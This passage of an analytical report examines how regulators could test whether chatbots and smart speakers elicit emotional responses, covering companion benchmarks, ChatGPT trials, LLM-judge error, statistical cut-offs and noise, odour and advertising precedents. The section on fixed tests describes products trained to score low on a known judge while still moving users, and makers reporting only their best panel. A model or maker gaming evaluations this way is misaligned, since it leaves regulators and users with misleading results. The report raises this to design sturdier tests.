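*X*ᵢⱼ is the overall score that judge *j* gives chatbot *i*, *θ*ᵢ is the chatbot's quality, *β*ⱼ is how far above or below the panel's average that judge tends to score, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the remainder. The *β* values sum to zero. Suppose three judges have *β* values of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5, and two chatbots each have a *θ* of 8. If the rules exclude the strictest judge for the first chatbot, it averages 8.25. If they exclude the most lenient judge for the second, it averages 7.8. The model estimates each *β* from all the scores and subtracts it, so both chatbots get about 8.

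The correction matters because, in English, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges (0.95 points) was larger than the gap between the first and twenty-third chatbots (0.91 points). The resulting rankings were very reliable. When the judges scored the conversations again, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. But the correction removes only a judge's general severity, and one judge remained especially strict towards Chinese models with downloadable weights.

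High reliability is weak evidence of what real users would feel, because the researchers trained the simulator to make characters open up after an empathetic reply. Only 2.28 per cent of the turns in their real data showed deep disclosure that the AI had earned, so they generated artificial examples to train the simulator. They also had no human counsellors for comparison.

A second benchmark, ECBench, applies attachment theory to models rather than their users. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 language models a 36-item questionnaire that measures how anxious or avoidant people are in close relationships. The answers from 26 models would count as secure in a person, and those from the other six would count as anxious. These results don't show whether users become attached to the models.

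Zhou and colleagues then had ten models, some instructed to adopt a particular attachment style, talk to one another as friends or couples. The model that started each conversation rated the other on questions such as how well it had understood. Models instructed to be distant generally scored worse. Four people also rated 192 of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.579, which for four raters means an average rank correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.94 for two LLM judges. Only two people, both graduate students, chatted with the models directly.

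Neither benchmark measures elicited emotion or effects on a user over weeks. A simulated user can produce a mood rating, but that rating would need to be checked against what real users report, as would an LLM judge's predictions.

### The ChatGPT trial

The best evidence about real users over time comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which ran a randomised trial alongside a study of ChatGPT's logs. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes with three types of topic. The modes were text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, and an engaging voice with more expressive speech and wording. The topics were anything the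 person chose, a daily personal question, such as what they were most grateful for, or a daily impersonal question, such as how historical events shaped technology.

The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. On average, people finished slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used voice were less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was about 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one.

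The two voices therefore ended up about 0.04 points apart, although the engaging one gave empathetic responses in 43 per cent of its messages and the neutral one in 29 per cent. A warmer style seems to have made little difference to the average person's dependence over a month. But none of the four outcomes measures how users react to a reply. A user could feel comforted every evening and finish the trial with the same scores. The dependence questionnaire also covers distress at being separated from the chatbot, which is a response to its absence rather than to its outputs.

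### Classifying millions of chats

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed ChatGPT logs with 25 classifiers, each a yes-or-no question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five cover broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 cover narrower points, such as whether the user seeks support or the assistant uses a pet name. The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. Most users' conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

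The classifiers check the narrower questions only after finding a related theme. An assistant that calls a cheerful user "sweetie" while planning dinner may therefore go uncounted, although a test of elicitation should catch such unprompted warmth. When the classifiers work message by message, one flagged message marks the whole conversation, so long conversations are more likely than short ones to be mislabeled. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

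They also surveyed 4,076 users, including some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to regard ChatGPT as a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The classifiers' results correlated with the survey answers, which is some evidence that the classifiers are valid, although the answers came only from people who chose to respond.

### Testing for emotional reliance

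OpenAI now tests new models for "emotional reliance", which *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of whether replies follow the company's policy on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that do not break the policy. The default ChatGPT model of August 2025 scored 0.507, and its October replacement scored 0.976.

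Clinicians also graded replies, and in conversations about emotional reliance they found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health topics. If they approved most replies, they would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician approved half the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each approved 80 per cent.

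By August 2026 the company had added simulated users who try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation, and a separate test of its stricter standards for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these scores for emotional reliance, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
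| Standards for under-18s | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Sol's scores were not significantly lower than those of the June model. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance when it tested the new model with real users. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than Sol on all six tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance.

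The scores for simulated conversations are calculated per message, so they look better than scores calculated per conversation would. If each of Sol's replies had an independent 3.9 per cent chance of breaking the policy, 55 per cent of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. At the June model's rate, 20 per cent would. Violations probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also made these conversations much harder than ordinary use.

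A company couldn't use a high score to claim the exemption, because a reply can comply with the policy and still affect the user emotionally. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good answer, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT replies that it is "really glad" the user enjoys their talks and that the user deserves connection with others too. The reply discourages reliance, but a lonely person could easily find it touching.

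### Separating the chatbot's effect from the user's

In an early analysis of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers gave a positive result three to ten times as often for voice chats as for text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations had the most emotional content, so voice itself probably doesn't explain the difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the log study counted conversations while the trial counted messages, and the trial's voices had special instructions. Still, the most likely explanation is that people who want to talk about their feelings tend to choose voice, while many of those who type are working.

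Random assignment can show cause and effect only for what the researchers assigned. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Those who talked longest finished the study lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot may not have been the cause, since lonely people may talk to it for longer.

Adjusting for time can also undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because matching people on time spent means comparing different sorts of people. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for the text group, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was typical of that group.

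A developer can also keep the user's side of the conversation fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in past conversations and a classifier labels the results. OpenAI uses it to predict how often a model will break its content policies, but a developer could use it to test whether a new model writes more emotional replies to the same people. If the old model generates its replies the same way, differences between users can't explain a difference between the two models' replies. But nobody receives the new replies, so the method can't show how anyone would react to them.

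### Comparing a chatbot with a neutral version

To measure users' emotional reactions, the maker of a companion app could randomly assign consenting new users to either its ordinary chatbot or a neutral-style version for four weeks. Both would have the same model, memory and crisis safeguards, but the neutral version would have instructions to leave out endearments and declarations of feeling. Each person should keep the same version throughout, because someone who has a warm chat on Monday will remember it during a neutral one on Tuesday. An LLM judge could check that the two styles differ.

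In randomly chosen conversations, the app would ask users to rate their mood at the start and again five minutes later, even if they had stopped talking. The interval is fixed because the warmer version may make conversations longer. Weekly questionnaires could cover attachment, reliance and loneliness separately. The analysis should keep everyone in their original group, including people who stop using the app, because those who stay with a dull chatbot may be unusually patient. The maker would therefore need to follow up with people who quit.

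Suppose 30 per cent of the ordinary group and 22 per cent of the neutral group report a change of at least *d*. The net effect of the style is then 8 percentage points. The maker would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size, fewer in total than in the ChatGPT trial.

The 8 points measure the effect of the app's style, not the elicitation rate for its outputs, because the neutral version also delivers bad news and asks about funerals. To count the effect of content as well, a court would need a third group for comparison, such as people who get the same information from a plain menu. A neutral style can also provoke reactions. In the ChatGPT trial, the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.3 per cent for the engaging voice. A flat reply to news of a death may hurt a user more than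 a warm reply would comfort them.

A drawback of testing new users is that they have no bond with the app yet. But switching established users to a neutral version could distress them. Chu and colleagues cite studies in which changes to companion chatbots caused intense grief and anger. The most attached users are also rare, at least on general-purpose chatbots. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, an experiment with 940 people would include only one or two who showed signs of heightened attachment. To learn how the app affects such people, its maker would have to recruit heavy users separately, and the neutral version could upset them most.

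## Setting a cut-off and the errors it carries

Testing single replies and running a four-week trial both produce a score, but the exemption requires a yes or a no. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off, the score above which an output or system counts as likely to elicit an emotional response. Every score contains some error, which matters most for products that score close to the cut-off.

### Why a good ranking can still misclassify

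An LLM judge can rank replies much as people do but score them too low for a fixed cut-off, as in the earlier comparison with two human coders. The same problem can arise in essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models gave 977 Brazilian practice essays marks out of 1,000. The models ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations with human marks of 0.47 to 0.56, but the strictest model's average mark was 219 points below the most lenient model's. Correlations don't reflect this difference, but it can change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the stricter models.

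Sunkavalli then corrected Nova Lite's average using 100 essays with human marks. Wrongful fails fell to 10 per cent of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1 to 16 per cent, so about a quarter of essays were still misclassified. Some of these apparent errors may be due to mistakes in the human marks. Applying a cut-off to emotional scores could cause similar misclassifications. In CompanionBench's English conversations, the judges differed more in severity than most of the chatbots did in quality, so whether a chatbot passed a cut-off could have depended largely on which judge scored it.

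Even an unbiased judge makes random errors. Their typical size is the standard error of measurement, or SEM:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If scores on a nine-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 2, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 2 × √0.10 = 0.63 points at a reliability of 0.90, and 2 × √0.50 = 1.41 points at a reliability of 0.50. Suppose the cut-off is 5 and an output's true score, meaning its average over endless repetitions of the test, is 6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the output will score below the cut-off about 6 per cent of the time at the higher reliability and 24 per cent at the lower. An output with a true score of 5.1 will score below it nearly half the time at either reliability.

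The SEM is an average for the whole scale. *Standard Error of Measurement* (Harvill, 1991) describes research on school tests in which the error was largest in the middle of the range, often more than twice its smallest value. A maker should therefore estimate the error near the cut-off.

Random error can also inflate the elicitation rate, as it would have for the listeners who rated the same sound twice. When a test compares a user's ratings before and after a message, the typical error in the difference is √2 times the SEM. With the same standard deviation of 2, this error is 0.9 points at a reliability of 0.90 and 2 points at 0.50. If a change of one point counts as a response, about 26 per cent of users whose feelings have not changed will appear to respond at a reliability of 0.90, and about 62 per cent at 0.50.

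### A panel close to the line

Suppose a court reads "likely" as more than half of users, and 56 of 100 panel members respond to a speaker's condolence. For a share *s* of *n* people, the usual 95 per cent interval is:

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*) = 0.56 ± 0.097

The interval runs from about 46 to 66 per cent, so the result doesn't settle whether the true share is above or below half. If the share stayed at 56 per cent, the maker would need about 263 people to exclude 50 per cent from the interval. The number needed rises steeply as the share approaches 50 per cent, reaching about 2,400 people for a share of 52 per cent.

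Even 263 people may be too few. If the true rate is 56 per cent, about half of all panels of that size will produce a lower figure, leaving the result undecided. For an 80 per cent chance of a clear result, the maker would need about 543 people. The interval also leaves out error in the neutral baseline. If the maker subtracts the share of a second group of 100 who report a change after a neutral text, the margin of error can grow from about 10 percentage points to nearly 14.

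The usual formula is also unreliable for small panels. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known answers and found that with 100 data points, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. If nobody in a panel of 20 responds, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to about 16 per cent. For 56 out of 100, the two methods give almost the same interval.

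A maker might replace the panel with an LLM judge that reads users' replies and decides who responded. The judge's mistakes then shift the measured share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978 that uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real responses that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of non-responses that it correctly labels as such:

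true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge counts 56 of 100 users as having responded, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected share is 0.26 / 0.60, or 43 per cent, which is below the cut-off. But the correction adds uncertainty. If the maker had estimated the two error rates from 100 users who responded and 100 who did not, the method would give an interval of about 24 to 61 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when two results are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can produce a false verdict. The same would apply to a product scoring close to a legal cut-off.

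### From one output to a whole system

The earlier example of a speaker's 300 remarks in a year showed how small chances add up. If a share *r* of a system's outputs crosses the line and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* outputs is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 1 output in 1,000 crosses the line, the chance that a sample of 1,000 outputs contains at least one that does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a sample of 10,000, it is more than 99.99 per cent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a widely used model would cross the line over a million times a day. A rule triggered by any such output would cover nearly every general assistant, so the test would no longer separate companions from other products.

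A small test can miss rare outputs. If about one in 1,000 of a system's outputs exceeds the cut-off, a developer that checks 1,000 outputs has about a 37 per cent chance of finding none that do. Finding none shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare outputs from small tests. They estimated how likely each query was to produce an unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A speaker manufacturer could use the same method to look for rare upsetting replies, but only if it had a scorer that could recognise them from the text.

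A rule could instead set a maximum share of outputs that may cross the line, but the result would then depend on the prompts. Suppose a speaker's replies cross the line 60 per cent of the time when a user mentions a death and 0.1 per cent of the time otherwise. If deaths come up in 1 prompt in 1,000, the overall rate is 0.16 per cent. If they come up in a tenth of the prompts, it is 6.1 per cent. The same speaker would meet a cut-off of 1 per cent in the first case and exceed it in the second, so the rule would also need an agreed set of prompts.

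The rule must also specify whether the result applies only to the prompts tested or also to others like them. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval, because a different sample of questions could have given a different score. A law about what a device does in people's homes needs this second kind of estimate. Asking the speaker the same 50 questions 20 times each would show how it usually answers them, but little about how it answers questions the test left out.

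Low rates are also hard for an LLM judge to measure. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 crosses the cut-off, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 1.1 per cent of all outputs, eleven times the true rate, and roughly 11 in 12 of the flags will be wrong. To correct for this, the maker would need to know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely. Even after a check on 1,000 outputs that don't cross the cut-off, that rate would be uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, six times the true rate of crossings. So people would have to review the flagged outputs.

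### The cost of each mistake

A false positive is a product that scores above the cut-off even though few users respond emotionally to it. Its maker pays for age checks, a crisis protocol and annual reports, and families put up with session limits they may not need. The maker may also remove kind replies to bring the score below the cut-off. A false negative is a product that scores below the cut-off even though many users do respond emotionally, and those users may then get no crisis referrals or reminders that they are talking to a machine. The operator is also at risk, because neither law treats passing a test as a defence. If a California court disagreed with the test result, the operator could owe at least $1,000 per violation.

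If a regulator could put a cost on each mistake, it could calculate how sure it needs to be before treating a product as covered:

required probability = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If the two errors are equally serious, the product should be covered when it is more likely than not to be above the line. If a false negative is nine times as serious as a false positive, a 10 per cent chance is enough. In the panel example, with no other information about the speaker, 56 responses out of 100 give about an 89 per cent chance that the true share is above half. With 44 responses the chance is about 12 per cent, so at nine to one the speaker would still be covered. With 43 it falls to 8 per cent, and the speaker would be exempt. Statistics can't determine whether nine to one is the right ratio, because that depends on how much a legislature values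 protecting users compared with sparing makers expense.

Testing laboratories handle the same trade-off by adding a safety margin, called a guard band, to the legal limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, warn that accepting a result exactly on the limit carries a risk of error of up to 50 per cent. If the margin is as wide as the 95 per cent uncertainty, the risk of wrongly accepting an item falls below 2.5 per cent, but the laboratory will reject more good items. ILAC also allows four verdicts instead of two: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail.

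For the speaker, a middle band would be simpler. With a panel of 100, the speaker would be exempt if 40 or fewer people responded emotionally, covered if 60 or more did, and reviewed more closely if the number fell in between. The review could use a larger panel, complaints and conversation logs. A larger first panel would narrow the band. With 400 people, only results from 181 to 219, or about 45% to 55%, would need review.

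The US Supreme Court has required similar caution in death-penalty cases. Florida used to treat anyone with an IQ score above 70 as not intellectually disabled and therefore eligible for execution. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court struck down that rule because it ignored the SEM. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), a defendant who scores 75 or below must be able to present other evidence of disability.

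Repeated tests create another problem. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the defendant had five IQ scores between 72 and 78, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding how judges should combine such scores. Alabama had suggested several methods, including using the average, the median or the highest score alone. A speaker's maker could exploit the same uncertainty. If the true response rate is 56 per cent, a panel of 100 users has about a 1 in 10 chance of showing fewer than 50 responses. A maker that ran five such panels and published only the lowest result would have about a 39 per cent chance of reporting fewer than 50. The rule for combining results therefore has to be set before the first test, and the maker has to report every run.

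### How a fixed test stops working

A maker that knows the prompts can train its speaker to answer them flatly without changing its other replies. One remedy is to keep the prompts private. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this to reduce the risk that models have trained on the test. NIST already has a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But a company also needs to know what standard it has to meet, so a regulator could publish the types of prompt and their proportions, such as 2 per cent about bereavement, and keep the wording secret.

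A result also applies only to the version tested. For example, the default ChatGPT model's score for emotional reliance nearly doubled in two months of 2025. A smart speaker may behave quite differently the day after its maker replaces its language model, even though the device looks the same.

The judge can change too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that average marks shifted in every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered marks for the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. One provider withdrew an older model partway through the study. If a regulator used a commercial model as its judge, products could therefore start to fail without any change by their makers, or the judge could become unavailable.

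Correcting the average doesn't always solve this. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three models score research proposals. The set of proposals in the top 30 per cent changed by 37 to 59 per cent between versions, although some of that change would occur even if the same version scored them twice. The newer version of one model, Mistral Small, gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific justification for each. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if only the average has moved, scoring everything again if the order has changed, and not using the new judge if the scores have bunched together. About 200 calls to the judge on a fixed set of items were enough to tell these cases apart.

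Storing old outputs also helps to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product, a problem that *Who Drifted* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studies. If the judge gives last year's stored replies higher scores this year, the judge has changed. In that study, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest needed about 100. Adding judges may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated.

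The hardest problem is a product whose score falls while its effect on users stays the same. Suppose the official judge scores emotional wording, and a maker trains its speaker to get low scores. The speaker might stop saying "I'm so sorry, that must be heartbreaking" and instead ask about the funeral two weeks later. Its score would improve, but the owner might be more moved than before. This can happen without the maker intending it, because training for a low score rewards anything that lowers the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation favours what machines can score easily over what evaluators want to measure. It advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For this test, that check must use what recipients feel. The evaluator must also repeat it after the maker has trained the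 product, because training can weaken the link between the score and the feeling.

AI tests often lack this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread gaps that undermine their validity. According to the summary of that review in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half reported no validation. A test of "emotional responses" would also start without an agreed definition, since neither legislature defined the term. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that fixing leaked questions and labelling errors makes a benchmark more reliable but not necessarily more valid.

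### A minimum protocol

A usable test would need to fix at least the points in the table before anyone collected data. An LLM judge could score all the outputs, as long as people also rated a random sample that included some low-scoring ones, because outputs trained to fool the judge would get low scores. The numbers assume a cut-off of half of users and would change with a different cut-off.

| Element | Minimum requirement |
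|---|---|
| Population | Users who would actually receive the output, given what the system knew about them, with separate results for children and for users who have mentioned a bereavement |
| Baseline | A plain acknowledgement of the same length and in the same voice, rated as neutral by other people and given to a randomly chosen comparison group |
| Panel size | 100 people for each output that the panel rates, and a fresh panel of about 550 if the result is undecided (up to twice that if the maker subtracts a baseline share) |
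| Prompts | At least 1,000 different prompts sampled from real use, with published categories and proportions but secret wording |
| Cut-off | The smallest change that counts as a response, the share of users who must respond, the share of outputs that may cross the line, and the limits of the middle band |
| Retest | A new test after any change to the model, its instructions, its memory or its voice; 100 stored outputs rescored whenever the judge changes; a new human panel every year; every result reported |

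The smallest change that counts as an emotional response should be well above the error in one person's ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 2 on a nine-point scale, about 3 per cent of unaffected users would be wrongly counted as affected with a cut-off of two points, compared with 26 per cent with a cut-off of one point. But the higher cut-off would miss milder feelings, which the statutes arguably include.

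The protocol also needs a default for a product whose status is still undecided after the second panel. Treating the product as covered puts the burden on its maker, which can pay for a larger panel or change the product, whereas exempting it leaves the risk with users, who don't have those options.

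## Other regulations built on measured human reactions

Regulators of noise, smells and advertising have already had to decide how strong a reaction must be before it counts, and how many people must have it. Noise researchers survey residents, odour laboratories use small panels of screened people, and companies that sue over a rival's advertising commission experiments on consumers.

### Noise annoyance

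To measure annoyance with aircraft, researchers survey people who live around an airport and estimate the average noise level outside each home. The standard question asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how much the noise has bothered, disturbed or annoyed them at home over the last 12 months or so. Researchers usually count those who answer 8, 9 or 10 as "highly annoyed". *Measuring Community Response to Noise* (Gjestland, 2024) says that T. J. Schultz, who introduced this measure in 1978, set the line that high to avoid trivialising annoyance. Researchers then plot the percentage of highly annoyed people at each noise level as a curve.

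The World Health Organization (WHO) based its noise limits partly on such curves. For WHO's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018), a group of experts chose the smallest risk they considered relevant, then looked up the noise level at which it occurs. For annoyance, they chose 10 per cent of people being highly annoyed. For sleep, they first considered 5 per cent being highly disturbed, but decided that this was too many and lowered it to 3 per cent. They left annoyance at 10 per cent because they considered it less serious.

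The curve for aircraft, where *L* is the average level in decibels with extra weight for evenings and nights, is:

% highly annoyed = −50.9693 + 1.0168*L* + 0.0072*L*²

The share of people highly annoyed by aircraft noise reaches 10 per cent at 45.4 decibels, which WHO rounded to 45 for its limit. Its limits for road and railway noise are 53 and 54 decibels, according to a summary by WBM (2018), an acoustics consultancy. WHO's limits are recommendations, but *On the Temporal Stability of People’s Annoyance with Road Traffic Noise* reports that many EU countries also set their limits where 10 per cent of people are highly annoyed.

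Noise level explains little of one person's annoyance. *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (Guski, Schreckenberg and Schuemer, 2017), the review behind WHO's curves, found that noise level accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in annoyance with aircraft, 17 per cent with railways and 11 per cent with roads. The British news posts explained a similar share of the variation in arousal, 13 per cent. A weak link between the stimulus and one person's reaction therefore doesn't rule out a standard, provided that the standard is about how many people react rather than which ones.

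Much of the remaining variation is predictable. A statistical model of annoyance with road noise, produced for CEDR, the association of European road directors, explained 70 to 77 per cent of the variation when it included many other influences besides noise level. But a limit in decibels averages over these influences, so the result depends on whom the researchers survey. At 65 decibels of road noise, the estimated share of highly annoyed people ranged from under 1 per cent in a small Vietnamese study to 56 per cent in an Austrian valley.

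Gjestland's *A Systematic Review of the Basis for WHO's New Recommendation* (2018) mainly criticises the choice of surveys behind WHO's aircraft noise limit. Half of the 12 surveys included only people aged 45 to 70, who tend to be more annoyed than younger adults. One took place near Milan two years after a crash at the city's other airport killed more than 100 people. When Gjestland used 18 surveys instead, six of them from WHO's set, the noise level at which 10 per cent of people were highly annoyed rose from 45 to 53 decibels. Gjestland also used a different method to fit the curve, so the choice of surveys may not explain the whole difference.

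The share of people counted as highly annoyed also depends on the questionnaire. In 43 surveys, nearly 27,000 people rated the same noise on both a numerical scale and a five-point verbal one. Counting the top two verbal answers as highly annoyed gave a higher share than counting the top three numbers, a difference equivalent to 6 decibels of noise. On WHO's curve for aircraft noise, going 6 decibels above the limit raises the share from 10 to about 20 per cent.

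Where the curve is shallow, a small change in the chosen percentage also makes a large difference to the limit. *The Burden of Disease Due to Road Traffic Noise in Hesse, Germany* points out that WHO's road curve is nearly flat between 40 and 55 decibels, a range that includes the road limit. If WHO had chosen 8 per cent instead of 10, the limit would have been about 6 decibels lower, and no noise level on the curve would have met a benchmark of 7 per cent.

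A change in survey method can also look like a change in people's feelings. US policy treats 65 decibels as the threshold for significant aircraft noise. Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Releases Long Awaited Study on Noise Annoyance* (2021) reports that between 60 and 71 per cent of residents were highly annoyed at that level in a 2016 survey near 20 airports, compared with 12.3 per cent in a 1992 study. Gjestland calculates that the gap between the new survey and an older European reference curve was equivalent to about 13 decibels, of which about 5 came from using a postal questionnaire instead of interviews and another 5 from a broader definition of "highly annoyed". The US aviation regulator, the FAA, is reconsidering the threshold, according to its *Noise Policy Review*.

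### Odour

Odour laboratories measure whether people can detect a smell, not whether they mind it. Under the European standard EN 13725, a laboratory mixes a sample, such as air from a pig farm, with odourless air and presents it to a panel at different strengths. The odour concentration is the number of times the laboratory has to dilute the sample before only half the panel can detect it. If that takes a 500-fold dilution, the sample contains 500 odour units per cubic metre. *Stationary source emissions* (EVS, 2022), from Estonia's standards body, calls this an "objective method", although it relies on people's sense of smell.

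The claim to objectivity depends largely on calibration. According to *Panellist Screening*, a guide from the equipment maker Scentroid, people qualify only if their detection threshold for n-butanol, an alcohol used as the reference gas, is between 20 and 80 parts per billion. They must also be at least 16, avoid food and cigarettes for 30 minutes beforehand, and stay away if they have a cold. The standard thus deals with differences between people by excluding those who are too sensitive to n-butanol or not sensitive enough.

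Laboratories can also check panel members' answers. In one type of test listed in Scentroid's *EN13725*, members have to choose which of several air streams contains the odour, so their choice can be marked right or wrong. A person's report of feeling comforted by a chatbot can't be checked in this way.

Even so, the measurements are imprecise. The 2003 edition of the standard requires two measurements of the same reference gas in one laboratory to agree within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time. A result of 300 units one day and 900 the next would be barely acceptable. Results from different laboratories will usually agree less closely, because the laboratories have different panels and equipment.

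One weakness is the assumption that a laboratory that performs well with n-butanol will do equally well with other odours. A panel member with average sensitivity to n-butanol may be unusually insensitive to hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs. Detectability is also a poor guide to annoyance, since a bakery and a sewage works could have the same odour concentration.

### Misleading advertising

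In the United States, a company can sue a competitor for false advertising under a federal law, the Lanham Act. The company generally doesn't need a survey if the advertisement is literally false, but if it is misleading in a less direct way, the company usually has to show how consumers understand it. A survey firm shows the advertisement to one group and a version without the disputed element to a control group, then asks both groups what the advertisement means.

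Suppose 35 per cent of people who see a rum label believe the rum comes from Cuba, and 15 per cent of those who see a control label believe the same. The net figure is 20 per cent. Subtracting the control removes people who would have said yes to almost anything or who guessed what the researcher wanted. *Control Foundations* cites a Texas case in which the court called the lack of a control the most significant challenge to a survey.

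Courts have no fixed cut-off, but a net figure of about 20 per cent is generally enough, according to Analysis Group's *Surveying the Truth* (2016). In 2002, however, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted about 15 per cent in a dispute over the name of the antacid Mylanta Night Time Strength.

Nine years later the same court ruled against a company that had survey evidence that consumers were misled about the origin of Havana Club, a rum that Bacardi made in Puerto Rico. According to Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*, 18 per cent of people in the survey thought that the rum or its ingredients came from Cuba. But the label also said "Puerto Rican Rum", and the court held that no reasonable consumer who read all of it could be misled, whatever the survey found. Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys*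 (2012) predicted that other defendants would use the same argument. Before that case, only one appeals court had ruled this way, and other courts had not followed it.

A judge couldn't easily reject a survey of chatbot users on the same ground because, as noted earlier, a feeling isn't a factual mistake.

Critics of advertising surveys can also challenge how the questions are worded. Analysis Group notes that there is no standard script, so each side can hire an expert who words them differently. Noise researchers agreed on a standard question more than twenty years ago, but results still differ between postal surveys and interviews.

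### What the three have in common

All three fields specify whose reactions count, what to compare them with, and what share of people must react.

| | Noise annoyance | Odour | Misleading advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reaction counts | Residents | A screened panel | The advertisement's intended audience |
| What counts as a reaction | A rating near the top of the scale | Detecting the smell | Taking away a false message |
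| Comparison | Residents exposed to less noise | Odourless air, with n-butanol to calibrate the panel | People shown a control version |
| Share of people | 10% | 50% | About 20% after subtracting the control |
| What the rule can limit | Decibels | Odour units | The advertisement |

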